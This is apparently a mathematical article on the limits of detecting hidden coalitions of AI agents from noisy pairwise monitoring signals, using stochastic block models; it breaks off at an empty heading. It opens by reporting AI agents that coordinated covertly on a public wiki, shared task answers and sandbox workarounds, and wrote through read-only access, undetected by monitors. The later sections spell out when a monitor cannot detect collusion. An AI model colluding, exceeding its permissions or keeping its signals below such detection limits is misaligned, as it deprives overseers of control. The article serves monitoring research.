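# Fundamental limits on detecting hidden coalitions among AI agents from noisy pairwise signals

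## The monitoring problem and the random-graph model behind it

Collusion monitoring is the search for coalitions, which are groups of AI agents that coordinate without their overseers' knowledge. Because coordination is a relation between agents, much of the evidence for it concerns pairs, such as two agents that make the same unusual choice or exchange more messages than their work requires. One such clue proves little, so an overseer has to combine many. For about fifteen years, probability theorists and statistical physicists have studied the closely related problem of recovering hidden groups from a sparse random network, and they have proved limits on what any method can achieve. These limits apply to collusion monitoring to the extent that the overseer's data resemble such a network.

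A recent example of what a coalition can look like comes from May and June 2026, when thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models used a nearly abandoned German wiki as a message board. In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues (2026) counted about 18,000 posts, in which the agents shared answers to a timed web-lookup task and ways around their sandbox restrictions. The agents had permission only to read the internet, but the wiki accepted edits through the kind of request that normally just loads a page.

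The researchers made the discovery without statistics. They went looking for agents on the open web after some 700 OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, in July. Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that they asked the language model Kimi K3 which kinds of software accept writes through such requests, and its list included early wikis. Stan (2026) reports in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that no monitoring system caught the activity, although Von Arx and colleagues believe that OpenAI found the board in June, a day before the edits all but stopped. The agents had written in plain words on public pages, but an overseer cannot count on that and has to ask what weaker traces would reveal.

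### From logs to pair scores

The abstract problem has n agents, each with a hidden group label. The overseer has a pair score, which is a noisy number or flag, for some or all pairs of agents. The score tends to differ from those of other pairs when both agents belong to the same coalition. The overseer must judge from the scores alone whether any coalition exists and who is in it.

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) poses much the same problem for language-model agents that have to reach a joint decision, although its monitor scores agents individually rather than in pairs. A hidden subset colludes, ranging from one agent to all but one, and the monitor knows neither its size nor its members. A population of n agents contains 2^n − n − 1 possible coalitions of two or more members, which is 1,048,555 for 20 agents. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion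 Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, treat monitoring as a choice between "nobody colludes" and "some unknown subgroup colludes". They know of no single test that is the most powerful against every such subgroup, and they doubt that one exists, because the best test probably depends on how many agents collude and how strongly their data differ from everyone else's. Any general statement about what an overseer can detect therefore needs a model that includes these two quantities as explicit parameters.

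A pair score might measure how often two agents act alike. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, recommend that platforms log bids, prices, allocations and calls to software tools, and an overseer can compute this frequency from such a log. The score might instead count the messages that pass between two agents, or the times one agent reads what the other has written to shared memory. An overseer with access to the models can also measure statistical dependence between two agents' internal activations. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) do this in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, reasoning that two agents may behave alike merely because they received the same prompt.

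The wiki logs show how much the choice of score matters. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) paired edits made to the same page within 24 hours of each other, counting only the 606 agents with at least five edits and leaving out eight generic pages such as the front page. Of the 27,162 pairs, 24,052 joined two different agents, but shuffling the agents' names across the edits produced even more cross-agent pairs. The dominant pattern was single agents building up their own pages in long sessions. Yet 4,320 revisions, nearly a third of the corpus, used the vocabulary of relayed messages, so the agents were plainly coordinating in a way this score did not detect.

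Murtuza also reports an error in the opposite direction. The first version of the analysis kept only the cross-agent pairs before shuffling, so the real data were bound to score the maximum the test could reach. The test returned "coordination" with a p-value of about 0.0005, and would have done so on any data.

The number of pairs to monitor is a further difficulty, because it grows with the square of the population. The 3,102 agents in Murtuza's full dataset form about 4.8 million pairs. *Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026), which studies covert communication through hidden states, assumes that a platform cannot capture activations for all pairs at scale. In its simulated auctions with 100 bidders, the monitor had to inspect at most 0.202% of all possible directed pairs, but only because it watched the scheduled exchanges inside a cartel that the experimenters had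 set up. An overseer who does not know which agents are in the cartel has to choose pairs blindly, and most of those pairs will be agents who have nothing to do with each other.

### The stochastic block model

The standard model of this situation is the stochastic block model, a random graph in which the probability of a link between two agents depends only on their hidden groups. *Stochastic block models with many communities and the Kesten–Stigum bound* (Chin, Mossel and colleagues, 2025) uses a symmetric form in which each of n agents receives one of q group labels uniformly at random. Each pair of agents then forms a link, independently of all other pairs, with probability a/n if their labels agree and b/n if they differ. The overseer sees the links but not the labels. A link represents a pair that the overseer has compared and flagged.

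Dividing by n keeps the number of links per agent bounded as the population grows. This is the sparse regime, and it suits an overseer who can make only a few comparisons per agent.

Two derived quantities are easier to work with than a and b. The first is the average degree d, the mean number of links per agent. An agent has about n/q others in its own group, each linked to it with probability a/n, and about (q − 1)n/q agents outside the group, each linked to it with probability b/n. Adding the two contributions gives

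d = (a + (q − 1)b) / q.

The other is the signal strength,

λ = (a − b) / (a + (q − 1)b).

The parameter λ measures how strongly links favor members of the same group. Two linked agents share a group with probability a/(a + (q − 1)b), which equals λ + (1 − λ)/q. When λ is positive, this is the probability that would result if a fraction λ of links went to a fellow member and the rest went to an agent chosen without regard to group. At λ = 0 links carry no information about groups, and at λ = 1 every link stays inside a group. Negative values, down to −1/(q − 1), describe groups whose members are less likely to link to each other than to outsiders, as colluders might be if they avoided being seen together. Together, d and λ determine a and b, since a = d(1 + (q − 1)λ) and b = d(1 − λ).

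*Slow Beats Fast at the Kesten-Stigum Threshold* (Ghandali, 2026) uses the parameters q = 5, a = 3 and b = 1 for illustration. We can apply them to an imagined fleet of 1,000 agents in five groups of exactly 200.

| | Pairs | Chance of a link | Expected links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same group | 99,500 | 0.003 | 298.5 |
| Different groups | 400,000 | 0.001 | 400 |
| All pairs | 499,500 | | 698.5 |

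The formulas give d = (3 + 4)/5 = 1.4, which matches the table up to rounding, since about 700 links with two ends each give 1,000 agents an average of 1.4 links. The signal strength is λ = (3 − 1)/(3 + 4) = 2/7 ≈ 0.29. A pair inside a group is three times as likely to show a link as a pair across groups, but there are so many more cross-group pairs that only three links in seven join members of the same group, and an overseer who acted on each flag separately would be wrong more often than right.

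Whether the links are informative when taken together depends on the product dλ², as derived in the next section. For two groups the critical value is 1, the Kesten–Stigum threshold. In the example the product is 4/35, or about 0.11. With b held at 1, a would have to rise from 3 to about 9.1 for the product to reach 1.

### Detection, weak recovery and exact recovery

An overseer may only need detection, which means deciding whether any group structure exists at all. Ghandali formally defines it as distinguishing the block model from a random graph with the same average degree and no groups, with an error probability that shrinks to zero as n grows. Detection does not require identifying any members, as Rose and colleagues also point out for collusion, but it may be enough to justify halting a run or starting an audit.

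Weak recovery means assigning agents to groups better than guessing. Group names are arbitrary, so the overlap between a proposed assignment and the true one is the largest fraction of agents on which the two agree under any renaming of the groups. Random guessing with q equal groups achieves an overlap of about 1/q. A method achieves weak recovery if, for some fixed ε > 0, its overlap is at least 1/q + ε with probability tending to 1 as the number of agents grows.

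Weak recovery is a low standard. With five groups, a method that reliably placed 21% of agents correctly would meet it, but would be of little use for deciding whom to suspend. The low standard makes the negative results stronger, because where weak recovery is impossible, no method can produce even a slightly informative division of the whole population.

Exact recovery means placing every agent in the correct group. In the sparse regime this is impossible at any signal strength, because some agents have no links. The chance that a given agent has no link inside its group is about (1 − a/n)^(n/q), which tends to e^(−a/q), and the chance that it has none outside tends to e^(−(q−1)b/q). The product is e^(−d). In the example, e^(−1.4) is 0.247, so about 247 of the 1,000 agents are isolated. The graph gives an overseer essentially no information about which groups these agents belong to, so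 a guess is right one time in five. On average, about 197 of them will end up in the wrong group, which caps the accuracy of any method at about 80%.

More comparisons reduce the number of isolated agents, but slowly. The expected number is n·e^(−d), where d is the average number of links per agent. It falls below one only when d exceeds the natural logarithm of n, which is about 6.9 for a thousand agents and 13.8 for a million. A monitor limited to a fixed number of comparisons per agent is therefore likely to produce a partial list of suspects, with no evidence either way about some agents.

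### Two senses of "undetectable"

A coalition can be undetectable because the data contain too little information to reveal it. For two groups with dλ² below 1, a graph with hidden groups so closely resembles one without them that no procedure can distinguish the two with vanishing error, however long it runs. The boundary of this region is the information-theoretic limit. Below this limit, an overseer needs more or better data, because a faster computer or a better algorithm will not help.

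A coalition can also be undetectable in the weaker sense that the data contain the answer but nobody knows how to extract it in a feasible time. Exhaustive search can always try every assignment of n agents to q groups and keep the one that best fits the links. But there are q^n assignments, or about 8 × 10^69 for 100 agents in five groups. A method is usually called fast if its running time stays below a fixed power of n. With five or more groups, there are signal strengths at which exhaustive search would achieve weak recovery but no fast method is known to. The evidence that none exists is considerable but indirect. Chin and colleagues prove that a large class of fast methods fails below the Kesten–Stigum threshold, and many researchers treat that class as a proxy for all fast methods. The proxy is only conjectured to be accurate, so a computational limit is less certain than an information-theoretic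 one.

The limit also concerns large populations. Twelve agents can be assigned to five groups in about 244 million ways, few enough for a single computer to check one by one. For a small team of agents, a lack of data is therefore more likely to limit detection than a lack of computing time.

Neither sense applies just because a particular detector has failed. Murtuza's pairing of edits gave evidence against coordination on a wiki where coordination was widespread, but a better signal could have been drawn from the same logs.

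### What the model assumes

The theorems in the following sections rest on three main assumptions. The first is that pair scores are independent once the group labels are fixed, so if we know each agent's group, a link between agents 1 and 2 does not change the probability of a link between agents 1 and 3. Idowu and colleagues call distinguishing coordination from correlation the fundamental challenge of monitoring AI agents, since shared training data or similar architectures can make uncoordinated agents look coordinated. Such shared causes would violate the independence assumption.

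The overseer must also choose pairs at random, so that every pair is equally likely to be compared, whatever its members are doing. This excludes an overseer who follows up on suspicious agents, or one who sees only pairs that happen to meet on the same page.

Finally, the population must be large. The results apply as n grows without bound while q, a and b stay fixed, and a sharp line separates success from failure only in that limit. At any finite size the change is gradual. In Ghandali's simulations, which go up to 300,000 vertices, it becomes steeper as the network grows. By comparison, the largest auctions that Kaur and colleagues ran had 100 bidders.

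The symmetric model also makes the simplifying assumption that every agent belongs to a group and that all groups are roughly the same size. A population in which a few agents collude and the rest act independently needs a different version of the model, with different limits.

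## The Kesten–Stigum threshold for two hidden groups

In the simplest case, a fleet of agents has split into two groups of about equal size. The average degree is d = (a + b)/2 and the signal strength is λ = (a − b)/(a + b). Since an agent has only d links on average, an overseer who wants more evidence about it has to look at the links of its neighbors and of their neighbors. Each step outward brings in more agents, but their labels are less reliable evidence about the original agent. At the Kesten–Stigum threshold, the gain in numbers exactly offsets the loss in reliability.

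### How evidence fades along chains of links

Suppose the overseer starts from one agent and follows its links outward. In a large sparse graph, these paths rarely meet again, because each new agent could link to any of n − 1 others, few of which the overseer has already reached. The first agent's surroundings therefore look like a tree in which every agent has about d further links. Mossel, Neeman and Sly (2012), in *Reconstruction and Estimation in the Planted Partition Model*, prove that the neighborhood and its hidden labels match a random labeled tree with probability tending to 1, out to a distance proportional to log n. In practice that distance is short. With d = 3, loops become likely after about two steps among 1,000 agents and after about five among a million.

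Banks, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Information-theoretic thresholds for community detection in sparse networks*, interpret λ as the probability that a link copies one agent's label to the next agent, which otherwise gets a fresh random label. In a chain of k links, every link copies the label with probability λ^k. Otherwise, the label at the far end is random and independent of the first. The two ends therefore agree with probability (1 + λ^k)/2, and their labels have correlation λ^k. With λ = 0.5, direct neighbors agree 75% of the time, but agents five links apart agree only 51.6% of the time.

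Against this decay stands the growing number of agents, about d^k at distance k. As a thought experiment, let someone tell the overseer all of their labels, written as +1 and −1, and let the overseer add them up. On average the sum leans toward the label of the starting agent by d^k · λ^k. If the labels varied independently, the random scatter of the sum would be about √(d^k). Signal over noise is therefore

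(dλ)^k / d^(k/2) = (dλ²)^(k/2).

Each further step multiplies the signal by dλ and the noise by √d, so the signal-to-noise ratio shrinks toward zero if dλ² is below 1 and grows if dλ² is above 1.

The labels are actually correlated because two distant agents on the same branch inherit the same copying errors. Ghandali allows for this and finds that the squared ratio at distance k is about r^k(r − 1)/(r^k − 1), where r = dλ². As k grows, the ratio still tends to zero below the threshold, but above it the ratio approaches √(r − 1) instead of growing without limit. The table evaluates both formulas for d = 3, with λ = 0.5 (r = 0.75) and λ = 0.7 (r = 1.47).

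| Distance k | Agents there | λ = 0.5, simple ratio | λ = 0.5, with shared errors | λ = 0.7, simple ratio | λ = 0.7, with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 1.47 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 81 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 2.16 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 4.67 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 43 million | 0.10 | 0.05 | 21.8 | 0.69 |

The correction does not change the threshold, which depends on whether the ratio vanishes. If the ratio does not vanish, even very distant agents provide some evidence about the agent at the start.

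For two groups, when dλ² is at most 1, the labels at distance k lose all their information about the starting agent as k grows, so no other way of combining them can succeed where adding them up fails. Kesten and Stigum found this threshold in 1966 while studying branching processes, in which particles of several types produce offspring. According to *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees* (Mossel, Sly and Sohn, 2022), mathematicians proved the impossibility below the threshold first for regular trees and then, by about 2000, for general ones. With five or more groups, cleverer calculations than the sum do retain information somewhat below the threshold.

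### The two-group theorem

On a tree, someone hands the overseer the distant labels. In a real network nobody does, and it is not obvious that the same threshold should apply. Decelle, Krzakala and colleagues (2011), in *Asymptotic analysis of the stochastic block model for modular networks*, conjectured that it does. They used the cavity method, a technique from the physics of disordered magnets, and stressed that many of their results were not rigorous. Substituting the formulas for d and λ gives dλ² = (a − b)²/(2(a + b)), so the conjectured boundary is

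(a − b)² = 2(a + b).

If b = 1, for example, a has to exceed 2 + √5, or about 4.24.

The conjecture has now been proved for two groups of roughly equal size in the sparse regime. No method achieves weak recovery when (a − b)² ≤ 2(a + b), and a fast method achieves it when (a − b)² > 2(a + b). A fast method therefore exists whenever weak recovery is possible, so no case requires exhaustive search. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) still treats this two-group result as settled.

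Mossel, Neeman and Sly proved the impossibility half of the conjecture in their 2012 paper, and their result is stronger than the conjecture required. At or below the threshold, for any two agents chosen before looking at the data, the probability that they share a group, given the entire graph, tends to 1/2. An overseer with two particular suspects in mind therefore learns essentially nothing from the graph about whether they belong together. This applies to typical pairs, which have no direct link. Two agents with a flagged link between them still share a group with probability (1 + λ)/2 on average, so each flag remains weak evidence about its own pair, but flags can't be chained together into a division of the population.

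The proof shows that the overseer's task remains impossible even when it is made easier. It gives the overseer the true labels of all agents at some large distance from the agent in question. Once those labels are known, the rest of the graph adds almost no information about that agent's label, and the problem reduces to the one on the tree. Missing links complicate the proof because they also carry information. When a is larger than b, two agents without a link are very slightly more likely to be in different groups, and each agent has almost n missing links. Mossel and colleagues show that their combined effect is negligible because the two groups are almost equal in size.

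Two independent proofs established the other half. Massoulié (2013), in *Community detection thresholds and the weak Ramanujan property*, counts the paths of a fixed length between every pair of agents, excluding paths that visit an agent twice. The length is proportional to log n, so the paths reach far beyond an agent's immediate neighbors. He puts the counts in a matrix, takes the eigenvector for its second-largest eigenvalue, and assigns each agent to a group according to whether its entry exceeds a cutoff. Earlier guarantees for sparse graphs required the signal to exceed the threshold by a constant factor that could be large.

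*A Proof Of The Block Model Threshold Conjecture* (Mossel, Neeman and Sly, 2015) also compares pairs of agents through long paths, but it gives each link a weight of 1 − d/n and each non-link a weight of −d/n, so that the average weight is zero. The algorithm multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the products. For paths of length k, the total averages about +s^k/n if the two agents share a group and −s^k/n if they do not, where s = (a − b)/2. As long as dλ² stays above 1 by a fixed margin, the scatter of this total is at most a constant multiple of its average size, though that constant grows without limit as dλ² approaches 1. Each pair's total is therefore weakly informative, and the algorithm can combine many of them because the totals for different pairs are nearly uncorrelated.

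This algorithm takes time proportional to n(log n)², which is close to the time needed to read the links, but its constant factor is so large that Mossel and colleagues did not implement it. Practical alternatives use non-backtracking walks, which never go straight back along the link they just used. *Bethe Hessian Recovery through the Kesten-Stigum Regime* (2026) proves that a related spectral method with a smaller, symmetric matrix also reaches the threshold.

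Just above the threshold, these proofs guarantee only weak recovery, but Mossel and colleagues prove that the share of misplaced agents tends to zero as dλ² grows without bound.

### What short cycles reveal

Detection means deciding only whether the fleet has split at all. With two groups, the way to decide is to count short cycles, which are closed loops of links such as triangles.

Consider a loop of k links among k agents. The first k − 1 links form a chain, whose two ends have labels with correlation λ^(k−1). The last link, which closes the loop, is likelier when those ends agree, and on average this raises its probability by a factor of 1 + λ · λ^(k−1). A graph without groups has d^k/(2k) cycles of length k on average, so a graph with two groups has

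(d^k / 2k) · (1 + λ^k).

Neither number depends on n if the average degree d stays fixed. With d = 3, a network without groups averages about 4.5 triangles, and one with two groups and λ = 0.5 averages about 5.1. The count follows a Poisson distribution with a standard deviation of about 2.1, so the difference of about half a triangle is too small to distinguish reliably from random variation.

Longer cycles are more numerous, but the presence of groups increases their number by a smaller proportion. For cycles of length k, the difference between the average counts with and without groups, divided by the standard deviation, is (dλ²)^(k/2)/√(2k). This is the ratio from the tree, apart from a slowly growing denominator. Above the threshold, the overseer can tell the two kinds of graph apart by counting long enough cycles, with an error that tends to zero. Below it, each additional cycle length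 contributes less than the one before, and the contributions add up to a finite total.

Mossel and colleagues prove that no other feature of the graph makes up for this. Below the threshold, the model with two groups and the model without groups are contiguous, so any event whose probability tends to zero in one model also becomes vanishingly rare in the other. If an overseer tunes a test so that its false-alarm rate shrinks to zero as the population grows, its chance of detecting real groups therefore shrinks to zero as well. Likewise, a test that misses almost no real split must raise an alarm in almost every population that has none.

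Contiguity still allows a test to do somewhat better than chance. The proof yields a formula that limits how much better. Let Y be the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed graph under the two-group model divided by its probability under the model without groups. When there are no groups, the average of Y² tends to

e^(−r/2 − r²/4) / √(1 − r), with r = dλ².

This is finite only when r < 1. Its logarithm equals the sum of r^k/(2k) over cycle lengths k ≥ 3, which is also the sum of the squared signal-to-noise ratios of the cycle counts. By this measure, short cycles account for the whole difference between the two models.

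Ghandali derives a separate limit for tests that use only cycle counts. The table gives both limits for a large population. The accuracy columns assume that groups are present half the time, and the last column gives the highest possible detection rate for a test that raises a false alarm in 5% of fleets without groups. The figures follow from the two formulas and a standard inequality, and do not appear in either paper.

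| dλ² | Accuracy, cycle-count tests | Accuracy, any test | Detection rate at 5% false alarms, any test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | at most 51.4% | at most 51.4% | at most 6.2% |
| 0.5 | at most 54.6% | at most 54.7% | at most 9.1% |
| 0.75 | at most 60.4% | at most 61.0% | at most 14.6% |
| 0.9 | at most 67.1% | at most 70.1% | at most 22.5% |

An alarm with these error rates might still justify a follow-up check that takes little effort, but halfway to the threshold the alarm is nearly worthless. Ghandali shows that tests based on increasingly long cycles become reliable exactly at the threshold, where dλ² = 1. Weak recovery is impossible there, so an overseer could learn that groups exist without learning anything useful about who is in them.

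The same limit affects an overseer who wants to measure how strong the coordination is. Fisher information expresses how precisely data can determine a parameter, and its inverse is a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimate. In Ghandali's calculation, cycles of length k contribute information about λ in proportion to k(dλ²)^k. For two groups with positive λ below the threshold, all cycle lengths together contribute at most

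d r²(3 − 2r) / (2(1 − r)²).

With d = 3 and dλ² = 0.5, this comes to 3 for a population of any size. If the overseer knew every agent's group, the links would provide 1.8 units of information per agent, or 1,800 for a fleet of a thousand. All the cycles in the fleet therefore provide about as much information as the labeled links of two agents.

Mossel and colleagues prove more generally that below the threshold no estimates of a and b converge to the true values as the population grows. Above it, they recover both parameters by counting cycles whose length is the fourth root of log n, rounded down. Taken literally, this formula gives a length of at least three, the shortest possible cycle, only when the population exceeds 10^35 agents. They note that other slowly growing lengths would also work, but the example shows that such a proof guarantees little at realistic population sizes.

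### The threshold in simulated networks

Simulations fill part of that gap. Ghandali generated two-group networks with d = 3 and up to 200,000 agents. The table shows the share of agents that a spectral method based on the Bethe Hessian matrix assigned to the correct group, compared with 50% for guessing.

| dλ² | 12,500 agents | 50,000 agents | 200,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 50.5% | 51.0% | 50.4% |
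| 0.90 | 53.3% | 52.2% | 51.4% |
| 0.95 | 56.7% | 54.9% | 51.9% |
| 1.00 | 56.9% | 55.0% | 55.2% |
| 1.10 | 62.4% | 61.1% | 61.4% |
| 1.20 | 68.0% | 66.0% | 66.8% |

Just below the threshold, accuracy falls toward 50% as the network grows, while above it accuracy stays about the same. This pattern matches the theorem, but each entry is an average over only two to four networks, and results near the threshold varied by several percentage points between networks.

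Accuracy also rises slowly once the signal passes the threshold. Ghandali tested belief propagation, a method that repeatedly updates each agent's group probabilities from those of its neighbors. In networks of 50,000 agents, it placed 64% of agents correctly at dλ² = 1.1, 80% at 1.5 and 90% at 2. Starting it from the true labels instead of random ones gave the same accuracy at all three values. A better starting point would have helped if the search had been getting stuck, so this suggests that with two groups the remaining errors come from missing information.

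Belief propagation can also be used to test the tree argument directly. If every agent starts with probabilities close to 50–50, each round of updates should multiply the small random deviations from 50–50 by |λ|√d, which is the square root of dλ². Ghandali measured this factor on 48 networks with two or five groups. The factor exceeded 1 on exactly the networks where dλ² exceeded 1, and for dλ² up to 1.3 it matched the prediction to within 0.006.

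Overseers who do not know a and b have to estimate them from the same graph, and the estimates can be misleading. Ghandali tested a standard procedure that alternates between estimating the groups and re-estimating the parameters, on 16 networks with two or three groups. When the initial guess put dλ² at 0.5, the estimate of λ never moved, even when the true signal was far above the threshold. When the initial guess was 2.5, the procedure recovered λ accurately in all eight networks where the true dλ² was 1.3 or more. But in the six networks with true values of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, all below the threshold of 1, its estimate of dλ² always ended between 1.06 and 1.09. A fitted value just above 1 is therefore not evidence that the groups are recoverable.

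### The share of flags that must be right

None of these papers is about AI agents, but the theorem sets a requirement for an overseer's flags. With two groups, a flagged link joins members of the same group with probability (1 + λ)/2. At the threshold, λ equals 1/√d, so the share of flagged links inside groups has to exceed (1 + 1/√d)/2.

| Average flags per agent (d) | λ at the threshold | Share of flags inside groups | Ratio a/b |
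|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.577 | 79% | 3.7 |
| 10 | 0.316 | 66% | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 55% | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 51.6% | 1.07 |

An overseer with three flags per agent needs almost 80% of them to be right, meaning that the two flagged agents belong to the same group. With a hundred flags per agent, 55% is enough. If the signal is half as strong, the overseer needs four times as many flags.

On average, an agent has a/2 links inside its group and b/2 outside it, a surplus of dλ. The groups become recoverable when this surplus exceeds √d, the standard deviation of the agent's total number of links.

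A bare majority of inside links is therefore not enough. Decelle and colleagues found a similar gap in a common benchmark with four groups and 16 links per agent. They calculated that any efficient algorithm needs each agent to have about 7 links inside its own group. Researchers had thought that anything above 4, the number expected by chance, should suffice, and had blamed failures on imperfect algorithms.

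Because λ enters as a square, its sign does not matter for two groups. Colluders that avoid each other too much therefore reveal themselves just as those that meet too often do. At d = 10, a pattern with only 34% of flags inside groups is as informative as one with 66% inside.

An overseer can also use the threshold to estimate how much data is safe to discard, as Massoulié points out for networks in general. Keeping a random fraction of the flags multiplies d by that fraction and leaves λ unchanged. If each agent has 100 flags on average and 60% of them fall inside groups, then λ is 0.2 and dλ² is 4. The overseer could therefore drop almost three-quarters of the flags before weak recovery became impossible, although accuracy would decline well before that point.

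For the same reason, less accurate flags can be more useful if there are enough of them. A strict rule might produce 3 flags per agent, 75% of them inside groups, while a lenient rule produces 20, 62% of them inside. The strict rule gives λ = 0.5 and dλ² = 0.75, below the threshold of 1. The lenient rule gives λ = 0.24 and dλ² = 1.15, above the threshold. An overseer judging individual pairs would prefer the strict rule, but only the lenient rule makes it possible to recover the groups.

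## How many pairs must be compared when each score is noisy

The threshold for two groups is stated in terms of flags, but a comparison that finds nothing suspicious is also informative. Many pair scores are numbers rather than flags, such as the fraction of decisions on which two agents agree. Every comparison takes log searches or computing time, whatever the result, so an overseer needs to know how many comparisons per agent are enough.

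Saade, Lelarge and colleagues (2016), in *Clustering from Sparse Pairwise Measurements*, give a formula for the number of pairs that must be compared in a simple model. Each of n agents belongs to one of q equally likely groups. The overseer compares each pair with probability α/n, so an agent takes part in α comparisons on average. A pair's score is drawn from the distribution p_in if the two agents share a group and from p_out otherwise. The paper is about grouping items in a dataset, so applying it to AI agents is an extrapolation.

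### The critical number of comparisons

The critical number α_c is given by

1/α_c = (1/q) ∫ (p_in(s) − p_out(s))² / (p_in(s) + (q − 1)p_out(s)) ds.

If the score takes only a few values, a sum replaces the integral. The formula is easier to read in terms of the quantity

w(s) = (p_in(s) − p_out(s)) / (p_in(s) + (q − 1)p_out(s)).

This is the signal strength λ of the block model, with the two probabilities of the score s in place of a and b, so with two groups a pair with score s shares a group with probability (1 + w)/2. A randomly compared pair shares a group with probability 1/q, so its score has density (p_in + (q − 1)p_out)/q. Multiplying this density by w² gives the expression under the integral, including the factor 1/q. Therefore 1/α_c is the average of w² over all compared pairs, and α exceeds α_c when

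α × (average of w²) > 1.

This is the Kesten–Stigum condition with comparisons in place of links and an average in place of λ². Because w is squared, one comparison with w = 0.5 counts as much as 25 comparisons with w = 0.1.

*An Information-Percolation Bound for Spin Synchronization on General Graphs* (Abbe and Boix, 2018) limits how much the scores can reveal when there are two groups and the noise is symmetric. Suppose each comparison is a link that is open with probability equal to the average of w², and closed otherwise. The paper proves that the scores contain no more information about whether two given agents belong together than the probability that a chain of open links joins them. If agents have at most one open link each on average, the network breaks up into small clusters, and two given agents almost never fall into the same one.

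### What mathematicians have proved

Heimlicher, Lelarge and Massoulié (2012) conjectured this threshold in *Community Detection in the Labelled Stochastic Block Model* for two equal groups and scores that take finitely many values. Lelarge, Massoulié and Xu (2015) proved the impossibility half of the conjecture in *Reconstruction in the Labeled Stochastic Block Model* by extending the argument for plain links. Abbe and Boix's bound extends the impossibility of recovery to normally distributed scores.

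Proving that detection is possible all the way down to the threshold took longer. In the sparse regime, Lelarge and colleagues could guarantee it only from about 44 times the critical number for a search over all equal divisions, and from more than 90,000 times for a fast relaxation of that search. Saade and colleagues conjectured that fast methods work all the way down to α_c, and sketched a proof for two groups and finitely many score values. In *Non-backtracking spectra of weighted inhomogeneous random graphs*, Stephan and Massoulié (2020) then used a spectral method to prove the conjecture for two equal groups and essentially any type of score, but left it as a conjecture for three or more groups.

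An overseer who only wants to know whether there are two groups does not save any comparisons, since Lelarge and colleagues prove that detection has the same threshold. Mossel, Sly and Sohn (2024), in *Weak recovery, hypothesis testing, and mutual information in stochastic block models*, show more generally that in a broad class of sparse models, weak recovery is possible if and only if detection is, except at the critical point.

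### Yes-or-no tests

The simplest pair score is a test that answers "same group" or "different groups" and is wrong with probability e in either case. Then w is 1 − 2e for one answer and −(1 − 2e) for the other, so its square is always the same, and with two groups

α_c = 1/(1 − 2e)².

A test that errs 30% of the time needs 6.25 comparisons per agent to beat guessing, one that errs 40% needs 25, and one that errs 45% needs 100. In *Spectral Detection in the Censored Block Model*, Saade, Lelarge and colleagues (2015) proved that fast spectral methods reach this limit. In their simulations of networks with 100,000 nodes and a 25% error rate, the methods began to beat guessing at about 4 comparisons per node, as the formula predicts.

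Placing every agent correctly takes many more comparisons. When the error rate e is near one half, each of the n agents needs 2 ln(n)/(1 − 2e)² comparisons. With 1,000 agents and 40% error, that is about 345 comparisons per agent instead of 25. With 45% error it is about 1,380, more than the 999 other agents, so the overseer would have to test some pairs more than once.

Half of the evidence comes from "different groups" answers. If an overseer with a 30% error rate keeps only the "same group" answers, each agent has α/2 flags on average and λ is 0.4. The condition dλ² > 1 then requires 12.5 comparisons per agent, twice as many as when the overseer uses both kinds of answer.

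Real tests seldom err equally in both directions, because monitors usually aim for few false alarms. Suppose the test is positive for a fraction h of pairs within groups and a fraction f of pairs across groups. The general formula then gives

α_c = (h + f)(2 − h − f) / (h − f)².

A test that catches only 10% of same-group pairs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, needs about 26 comparisons per agent to find the groups, about as many as a test that gives the wrong answer 40% of the time.

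### Graded scores

Now suppose the scores are normally distributed with the same spread everywhere, and the mean is higher within groups by δ standard deviations, called the shift. Saade and colleagues work out an example with a shift of 1.5, where the critical number is about 2.63 for two groups and 5.5 for three. The value for three groups rests on the conjecture, but in simulations with 100,000 items, all three of their methods started to work at the predicted points for both two and three groups.

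For small shifts and two groups there is a simple approximation. If s is the distance of a score from the midpoint between the two means, then w(s) = tanh(δs/2), which is close to δs/2 when δ is small. The average of s² is about 1, so the average of w² is about δ²/4, and

α_c ≈ 4/δ².

Adding 1 to the approximation brings it within about 2% of the exact value for shifts up to 1. For q equal groups, the same steps give q²/δ².

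Researchers who test detectors usually report the AUROC, which is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Here a positive case is a pair within a group. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of √2, so for normal scores

AUROC = Φ(δ/√2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The table uses these formulas to convert between the measures for two equal groups. Its last two columns show what happens if the overseer reduces each score to a yes-or-no answer by placing a cutoff at the midpoint.

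| Shift δ | AUROC | Comparisons per agent | Error rate with a cutoff | Comparisons per agent with a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.556 | 101 | 46.0% | 158 |
| 0.5 | 0.638 | 17.0 | 40.1% | 25.7 |
| 1.0 | 0.760 | 4.9 | 30.9% | 6.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.856 | 2.6 | 22.7% | 3.3 |
| 2.0 | 0.921 | 1.8 | 15.9% | 2.1 |

For weak scores, applying a cutoff at the midpoint raises the required number of comparisons by more than half, because a score just above the midpoint then counts the same as one far above it. An overseer should therefore store the scores themselves.

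The overseer can reverse the formula to calculate the shift from a published AUROC. An AUROC of 0.6 corresponds to a shift of 0.36 and about 32 comparisons per agent. This conversion assumes normal scores with equal spread. Two detectors with the same AUROC can have different critical numbers if their scores are distributed differently.

### Repeated looks at the same pair

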